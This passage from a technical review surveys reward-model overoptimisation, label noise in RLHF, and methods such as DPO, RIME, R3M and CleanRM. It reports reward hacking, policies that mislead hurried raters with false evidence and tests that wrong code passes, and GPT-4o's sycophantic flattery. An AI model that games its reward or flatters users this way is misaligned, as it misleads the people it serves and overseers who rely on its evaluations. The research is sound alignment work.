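Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by varying it from 600 to 300,000 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. They then sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, although a curve based on log M fitted just as well for the smallest reward model.

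This test is milder than it sounds because Bradley-Terry errors mostly affect pairs of similar quality, whereas a careless rater may also reverse labels on pairs with a clear winner. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-N and an idealised calculation that reweights existing answers, rather than training policies with reinforcement learning.

### When the KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether the penalty works can depend on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

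A reward model's score can be written as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while their true reward stays about the same as that model's.

Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces a hugely overrated answer. If it produces answers overrated by t with probability 1/t, its average score rises by about 1. If the starting model produces such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

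(1/t) log[(1/t) / q]

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of the error, t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less KL divergence as the errors get larger, whereas with the light tail the required divergence stays near 1. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward rise without limit.

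The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each of two models and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of them. They also searched for text that would get an extremely high score. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

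Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that researchers see. The more likely cause is that the errors depend on what the policy writes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence condition seems to fail in practice. Their negative result shows that bad policies with a high score exist, but not that training would find them. Limiting the reward model's maximum score rules out the extreme case, but a policy can still exploit smaller errors.

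### AlpacaFarm: adding noise to simulated raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) separated wrong labels from the other causes of overoptimisation, which the gold-model experiments hadn't done. They did this in *AlpacaFarm*, while building a cheap substitute for human raters.

They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 10,000 example answers. It wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and three kinds of rater labelled the pairs:

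- **People:** 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions.
- **A noisy simulated pool:** 13 combinations of prompt and language model, with 25% of the labels reversed at random.
- **A single GPT-4 prompt:** the same model with the same instructions every time, set to answer without randomness.

The simulated pool without reversals agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Some individual GPT-4 prompts agreed with the majority slightly more often than the pool did.

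The researchers then optimised policies against reward models trained on each set of labels. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, it kept rising.

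To find out why, Dubois and colleagues used best-of-N to test the random reversals and the variety of raters separately. They also estimated how variable each kind of rater was by checking how often a new label differed from the majority of three others.

| Rater | Variability | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% reversed | 0.43 | Yes, the strongest in the best-of-N test |
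| One GPT-4 prompt, with reversed labels | Not given | Apparently yes |
| 13 simulated raters, none reversed | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Random reversals therefore mattered more than differences between the simulated raters. In a further test with reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, overoptimisation appeared only at 25% and above.

A possible explanation is that noisy labels act like a smaller set of clean ones, because noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/J². A 25% flip rate gives a J of 0.5, so 10,000 labels carry roughly as much information as 2,500 clean ones. At 35%, they carry about as much as 900. Gao and colleagues had already found that fewer labels lead to more overoptimisation. The 1/J² rule is only approximate for comparisons, and the thresholds would probably change with the size of the dataset and the number of answers the policy can choose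 from.

The result for GPT-4 has a weakness. The same GPT-4 prompt provided the training labels and judged the final answers, so the test could not reveal errors that the prompt made consistently. Human judgements of the trained models are more informative:

| Model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
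| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated pool | 43% |

Consistent labels from GPT-4 improved the model by six percentage points, while labels from the noisy pool gave no improvement. Human labels still worked best, though they varied more than GPT-4's. Consistent labeling keeps random errors out of the reward model, but the labels also have to reflect what people want.

The noisy pool still ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. All the trained models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and answered simple, single-turn instructions, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

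### Ensembles and averaged reward models

If random label errors cause reward models to make different mistakes, comparing several models should expose some of those mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold model and either perfect labels or labels with 25% reversed. They trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

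The example below compares these methods on three answers, each with a true reward of 2 or 2.5. The last column subtracts half the variance.

| Answer | True reward | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 from every model | 4 | 4 | 4 |

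One model overrates answer A, so the mean wrongly ranks A above B, but the other two methods rank them correctly. All five models overrate answer C, so every method ranks it first.

In the experiments, all three methods improved the final gold score of best-of-N by up to about 30% with perfect labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not, even when the policy chose from 12,500 answers.

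Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

The five models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training data. They all learned from the same reversed labels, which may explain why averaging was not enough. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, just as it does not remove a calibration error that affects every sensor reading.

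Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, but do not eliminate it.

Ensembles also take more compute, because every reward model has to score every answer. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model reduces this compute. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean of the separate scores. For neural networks trained from the same starting point, the result can be close to that mean, but this isn't guaranteed. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the models, but it keeps the errors they share. The averaged model also produces only one score, so it can't show when the original models would have disagreed.

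In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to two interacting causes, noisy labels and the tendency of neural networks to rely on shortcuts such as length. Instead of an ensemble, they use a single model that estimates its own uncertainty and bases each score on a few features. This could reduce accidental associations, but a feature that raters consistently reward may still look like a genuine sign of quality.

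### Errors that raters share

Raters often share preferences, and human raters in the AlpacaFarm experiments preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. Taken alone, these rates would make a reward model score longer answers about 0.49 higher and answers with lists about 0.80 higher. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information, but it leads to error when the policy adds length that doesn't help.

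Training made the answers much longer. They averaged 278 characters before training, 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human labels, and 496 after 200 steps. The longer answers could also contain new mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited "the German people". The PPO model gave a short history of the city that described Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as its mayor.

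Length also affected the evaluation. People preferred the PPO model to Davinci003 in 55% of comparisons, and ChatGPT to Davinci003 in 53%. But the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons in a similar automatic test, while the PPO model won 44%.

Removing the preference for length isn't a complete solution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Win rates still rose and then fell, following the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy can still exploit features other than length.

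Raters also tend to approve flawed answers that sound confident or agree with them, according to earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. If 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a majority vote of three randomly chosen raters picks the wrong answer 78% of the time, and a vote of 101 almost always does.

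### Answers that persuade hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on raters' judgements makes its wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions from each task. Raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program.

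The reading models were trained against either a reward model for judging arguments or one fitted to general user preferences. The programming models received a reward of 1 if their code passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | FPR before training | FPR after training |
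|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, argument reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The raters put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

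The trained reading models produced more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

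The rise in the false positive rate also means that a correction based on error rates from before training would no longer be accurate. The same risk applies to the vision model that judges computer tasks.

The reading results need qualifying because of how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments). By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy often had no way to find the correct answer. Neither reward model received the story, so neither could reliably reward a correct answer.

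Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward hacking.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their follow-up test doesn't support such a strong claim. When they removed the information again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must have made some difference. They also tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

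*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortening texts is common in training and that withholding the story simulates raters who don't have time to check it. Raters' lack of time is a realistic problem, but the original paper didn't mention either choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

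The human study still shows that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, but not that ordinary training usually has this effect. The risk is greatest when the policy can't find the correct answer and the reward model can't check it, because persuasion becomes the easiest way to earn reward. The programming results are less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the faults corrected.

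### User feedback and GPT-4o

A shared preference for agreement affected a widely used product in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 25 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please the user. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

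The ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said that this weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. If user ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when

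0.8w > 0.6(1 − w)

which is true for any w above about 0.43. At w = 0.4 the policy learns to be candid, and at w = 0.5 it learns to flatter. The ratings are equally biased in both cases, but the primary reward outweighs the bias only in the first.

Checks before the release didn't stop it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of positive results from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. If users reward agreement when they rate individual answers, they may also prefer the more agreeable version in an A/B test. The test would then repeat the error it is supposed to detect, just as five reward models trained on the same wrong labels can all make the same mistake.

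In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that feels good at first but turns out badly, although long-term feedback is slower to collect and harder to link to a particular answer. OpenAI's accounts don't give enough detail to separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the update's other changes.

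### Raters who want different things

Raters sometimes disagree without either making an error. One may want a brief answer and another a detailed one, and both may label every pair correctly by their own standards. A reward model trained without rater identities has to fit a single score for each answer to both raters' labels.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the brief answer with a reward gap of 3, and the other 40% prefer the detailed answer with the same gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the brief answer wins

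0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.047 ≈ 59%

of comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 0.37. The reward model treats the two answers as nearly equal, although almost every rater has a strong preference. A policy that maximises this reward still chooses the brief answer every time, so 40% of people never get what they want.

The same labels could come from a group in which everyone prefers the brief answer but reverses 40% of their labels by mistake. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Correcting for a 40% flip rate would restore the gap of 3, which is right only if the minority labels were mistakes rather than real preferences.

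The fitted score also does not measure the average benefit to raters. Suppose 60% prefer the brief answer with a gap of 2, while 40% prefer the detailed answer with a gap of 6. If these gaps are comparable between people, the detailed answer is better on average by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Raters still choose the brief answer in about 53% of comparisons, because each label records which answer a rater chose and not how much the choice mattered to them.

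Real disagreements among raters can also give shared biases more influence. If half the raters want caution and half want directness, their labels on that question cancel out. If most of them also prefer longer answers, length may become the clearest signal left in the data. The policy then learns to give longer answers, even if none of the raters considers length important.

Removing raters who disagree with the majority makes the labels more consistent, but it may also exclude people with different preferences. Dubois and colleagues chose crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers, then dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about 50% of the time. Random guessing would produce the same rate, so the rater was plausibly careless, but low agreement with GPT-4 doesn't rule out unusual preferences. Asking the same person to judge some pairs twice would provide better evidence of which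 explanation is right.

After the GPT-4o episode, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference", as quoted by The Verge Today. It planned to give users more control over the model's behaviour. That can accommodate different preferences for tone or length, but it doesn't remove the bias towards agreement, because a model that adapts to each user can also learn what that user likes to hear.

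## Training reward models to withstand wrong labels, from 2023

From 2023, researchers changed how models learn from preference labels so that wrong labels would do less damage. Some assumed that a certain fraction of labels were flipped and adjusted the loss to allow for it. Others tried to find the wrong labels and discard them, reverse them or give them less weight. Many of these methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

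### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It has the same goal as the usual reinforcement learning step, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the policy that does this best is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

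r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. For a label that prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, the margin between their implicit rewards is

m = β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

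DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry model and minimises the loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. If β is 0.1 and training has made y₁ 20 times as likely and y₂ half as likely, the margin is 0.1 × (3.0 + 0.7) = 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that a rater prefers y₁.

DPO removes a training stage, but wrong labels then affect the policy directly. Standard DPO also uses a fixed set of labels, so raters never see the policy's new answers and can't mark down any that exploit a loophole. The losses below also work for an ordinary reward model if m is the difference between its scores for the two answers.

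### Three ways to use the same flip rate

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways a designer can use ε, the share of labels that raters reverse at random, when that share is known.

Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss instead. This is the 2013 correction for noisy labels, which Wang and colleagues had also adapted to rewards:

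corrected loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The third treatment builds the chance of an error into the predicted probability:

built-in error loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

With ε at 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

The first two losses become easier to compare with the identity ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, which holds because σ(m) is always eᵐ times σ(−m). Substituting it gives

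smoothed loss = ℓ(m) + εm

corrected loss = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing raises the loss when the margin is large, whereas the correction lowers it. If many raters label the same pair, the wrong labels keep the margin from growing too large, and the corrected loss averages out to the ordinary loss on correct labels. If the pair has only one label, no opposing label on that pair limits the margin, and the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. With ε at 0.25, the loss is about −5 at a margin of 10 and −50 at a margin of 100. The model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of a label that may be wrong. In practice, similar pairs with opposite labels limit this somewhat.

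The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin in its own favour (the negative slope of the loss) when ε is 0.05. The label contradicts a margin of 5 in the second column and agrees with a margin of 5 in the third. The last column gives the gap that each loss would fit with unlimited labels on a pair whose true gap is 3.

| Loss | Push, label contradicts | Push, label agrees | Fitted gap (true gap 3) |
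|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.007 | 2.28 |
| Smoothed | 0.94 | −0.04 | 1.87 |
| Corrected | 1.05 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Built-in error | 0.11 | 0.006 | 3 |

Smoothing barely weakens a label that contradicts the model, and it shrinks the fitted gap further. The corrected loss and the built-in error both recover the true gap, but only the built-in error largely ignores a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. The corrected loss gives every label, right or wrong, an extra push of ε/(1 − 2ε). This is only 0.06 when the flip rate ε is 5%, but it is 2 when ε is 40%, twice the strongest push any label has under the ordinary loss.

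The built-in error therefore looks safer when each pair has one label, as long as the model isn't already confidently wrong.

### RIME: filtering labels by their loss

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) works without a known flip rate. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

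To choose a cut-off, suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The reward model then gives the better clip in each pair a probability of at least e^−ρ. A reversed label on that pair has a probability of at most 1 − e^−ρ, so its loss is at least

−log(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. The calculation assumes that the model already fits the correct labels well.

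RIME estimates ρ as the highest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update. It then raises the cut-off by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, because the agent keeps reaching new situations in which the reward model fits even correct labels badly. This multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training. The reward model learns from the labels whose loss is below the cut-off. RIME also reverses any label with a loss above 3 log 10 ≈ 6.9, meaning the model gave the labelled winner a probability below 0.1%.

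A filter like this can reinforce its own early mistakes, so RIME gives the reward model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited, and the reward model learns to predict that reward. PEBBLE, the algorithm that RIME extends, keeps only the policy from this phase and resets its value estimates, and its performance drops when training on labels begins. RIME keeps the policy, the value estimates and the reward model.

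Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher that reversed up to 30% of its labels. The table shows results for four tasks with 30% of labels reversed. The first two columns of results give the average return, and the last two give the success rate.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
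| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing made almost no difference, as expected from the table of losses. A simple filter that discards the worst-fitting labels achieved much of RIME's gain, though the researchers had set its limit to the true flip rate. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on Hammer.

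On Walker, the filter and the warm start worked only when combined. The filter alone scored 457 and the warm start alone scored 483, while using both together scored 741.

Filtering doesn't remove the harm from noise either. The researchers gave all methods more labels at higher flip rates, doubling the number for most tasks and quadrupling it for Hammer at a 30% flip rate. Without the extra labels, RIME's score at 30% fell to 493 on Walker and 117 on Quadruped, and its success rate fell to 39% on Button Press and 2% on Hammer.

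In a small test with human labels, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The labels that disagreed weren't necessarily wrong, because the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip. If so, the test shows that RIME learned a recognisable backflip from inconsistent labels, but not that it identified the wrong ones.

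### R3M: wrong labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own adjustable excuse. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δ to the margin, so the probability of the label becomes σ(m + δ). A large offset can explain a label that the rewards cannot. To stop the model from excusing everything, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the size of each offset:

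−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

The best offset has a simple formula, so the method adds almost no computing time:

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}

With λ = 0.6, log(1/λ − 1) is about −0.4. A label that contradicts a margin of 5 gets an offset of 4.6, while a label with a margin above −0.4 gets none. With the offset in the loss, the first label's push falls from 0.99 to exactly λ, or 0.6.

λ caps how strongly any label can influence the reward model, which limits the damage from any single mistake. But with a low cap such as λ = 0.05, every label with a margin below 2.9 gets an offset, including correct labels on close pairs and, at the start of training, all labels. With a higher λ, R3M can single out a few labels, but it weakens them only moderately.

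Bukharin and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. Their error bound includes the share of wrong labels. If raters reverse 5% of labels, that share stays at 5% however many labels the designer collects, so the guarantee doesn't cover a constant flip rate.

On three simulated robots, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Its advantage was clear when raters mostly confused clips of similar quality. At the highest level of this noise, R3M's policies averaged 73% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56% for the ordinary loss. R3M helped much less when the researchers reversed the clearest comparisons in each batch. With about a quarter of labels reversed this way,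 the averages were 21% for R3M and 13% for the ordinary loss. A reward model learns what matters from the labels on clear pairs, so reversing them leaves little reliable evidence for identifying outliers.

The researchers also applied R3M to DPO on two unaltered sets of human labels, Anthropic's HH conversations and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for conversations and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each test used 800 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the gains are probably real but not certain. On the summaries, a simpler method that trained once, dropped the pairs with small learned margins and trained again did slightly better but used twice the compute.

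R3M gave an offset to 1.2% of the conversation labels, while Cleanlab flagged 39% in the same collection. Each figure depends on how the method defines a suspicious label, and R3M's also depends on the designer's choice of λ.

### How much random noise reward models tolerate

A reward model may need little protection if it already learns well from noisy labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested this with graded labels, for which raters chose one of seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The reward model learned both the scores and six thresholds that divide the possible score differences into seven bands. A label of "slightly better" then assigns the difference to a particular band, which a plain preference label can't do.

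With clean labels, their best model averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. When the researchers replaced 25% of the training labels with random ones, performance matched the clean result, and according to the paper the model still learned meaningfully with 50% replaced. Shifting labels by one level did even less harm. Even when they shifted every label, the average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, because the thresholds could move to compensate.

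Replacing half the labels at random makes only about 21% of all labels favour the wrong answer, because a random choice among seven levels favours each answer three times in seven. The replaced labels carry no information and the rest are intact, so J is 0.5, the same as for a flip rate of 25%. Random errors of this kind preserve the order of the answers, and RewardBench tests only that order.

Noise can do more damage once a policy trains on the labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more flipped labels could lower a policy's win rate by 30%. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, overoptimisation appeared once 25% of labels were reversed. These findings are consistent with the RewardBench result, because training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a fixed set of test pairs may contain few of them.

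Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their reward model makes milder mistakes. It misranked 282 pairs on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model, and the average margin of its mistakes was 0.5 instead of 3.8. The drop in errors is meaningful, but the drop in margin is harder to interpret because the method penalises large thresholds and so may produce smaller scores overall. A margin of 0.5 on a compressed scale could affect a policy as much as a larger margin on a wider scale.

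### When the flip rate depends on the pair

So far, most of these methods have been tested on errors spread roughly evenly across the labels. Xu and colleagues tested errors that depend on the answers. They used a random formula to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as the length of the two answers, then reversed the label of every pair whose probability was above 80%. They adjusted the formula to reverse between 10% and 40% of the labels.

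The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on two datasets. Accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judges the policy's answer better than the starting model's. Each cell gives the result with unaltered labels, then with 40% of them reversed.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
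|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% → 52% | 67% → 64% | 99% → 59% | 87% → 27% |
| Label smoothing | 67% → 54% | 67% → 67% | 99% → 61% | 88% → 49% |
| Corrected loss | 70% → 48% | 66% → 58% | 97% → 57% | 77% → 54% |
| FA-DPO | 73% → 71% | 67% → 70% | 100% → 99% | 89% → 79% |

On HH_Golden, DPO scored 94%, 84%, 73% and 59% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels reversed, close to the share of labels that were still correct. A model would score that share if it learned every label as given, getting most kinds of pair right and the rest backwards. Smoothing and the corrected loss can't fix this because they apply a single flip rate below one half to every pair. Nearly all labels are wrong among the affected pairs, so a method that follows the majority label learns the wrong preference.

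DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback fell only from 67% to 64%, even though its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on noisy labels can apparently still improve a policy's answers, perhaps in their general style, even when the policy's implicit reward ranks individual pairs badly.

FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' method, uses the built-in error loss but estimates a separate ε for each pair. A logistic model predicts ε from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the policy. A label has no influence when its estimated ε is 0.5, and above 0.5 it pushes the policy toward the answer it marks as worse. The policy first learns from the labels as they are. FA-DPO can then detect that the labels on, say, long answers contradict what the policy has learned elsewhere, and reverse their effect.

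The test favours FA-DPO because it estimates the label errors with the same type of formula that produced them, although the researchers made the task harder by restricting it to the length features. With unaltered labels, its win rate was no better than DPO's on UltraFeedback and less than two points higher on HH_Golden.

FA-DPO also can't represent the shared preference for longer answers that the AlpacaFarm raters showed. Its features include the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so it estimates the same flip rate whether the longer or the shorter answer is better. But a rater who always picks the longer answer is wrong exactly when the shorter one is better. If raters really want something different from long answers than from short ones, FA-DPO may treat that preference as an error and reverse it.

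### Comparing labels on similar answers

Pan and colleagues, who made the Cleanlab estimates, look for labels that disagree with those on similar answers. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport to match the labelled answers with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is larger if their answers differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree.

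Suppose raters labelled three of four nearly identical answers "good" and one "bad", and the model predicts "good" for all four. The "bad" label is then a poor match for the prediction on any of these answers. If the method had to match every label, the model would have to move towards the wrong one. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the labels, so it can leave the "bad" one unmatched. The researchers set that share to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

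In tests with injected errors, SelectiveRM explained more of the variation in the true labels than any of the 15 other methods. On HelpSteer, it explained 31%, compared with 9% for ordinary training. But Pan and colleagues chose three datasets with little estimated noise so that they could treat the original labels as correct. They didn't test the method on HH or SHP, where it would discard more than a third of the labels.

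SelectiveRM assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores. A single wrong digit can make an otherwise correct solution worthless while hardly changing its meaning, so the method could discard the label that correctly marked the solution as wrong. It also fails when raters share a bias. If they labelled three of the four answers "good" because all four sound confident, the method would discard the only accurate label. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern.

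### CleanRM: calibrating with a few clean labels

Researchers generally can't tell from noisy labels alone how the error rate varies from answer to answer. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small set of labels that they assume to be correct, such as those from an expert audit. These made up 5% of the training data in their experiments.

CleanRM works with single answers labelled good or bad. A small network predicts a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each answer. The method then uses these rates in the 2018 reward correction to estimate each true label.

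Optimal transport measures how far the recovered labels are from the clean labels on similar answers, and training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce that distance. If raters approve most long answers but experts reject many of them, the network can learn a high false positive rate for long answers. In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy labels using the corrected loss, with a separate pair of rates for each answer.

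For the tests, the researchers trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to decide how often to flip each label. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
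| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with built-in error instead of the corrected loss | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

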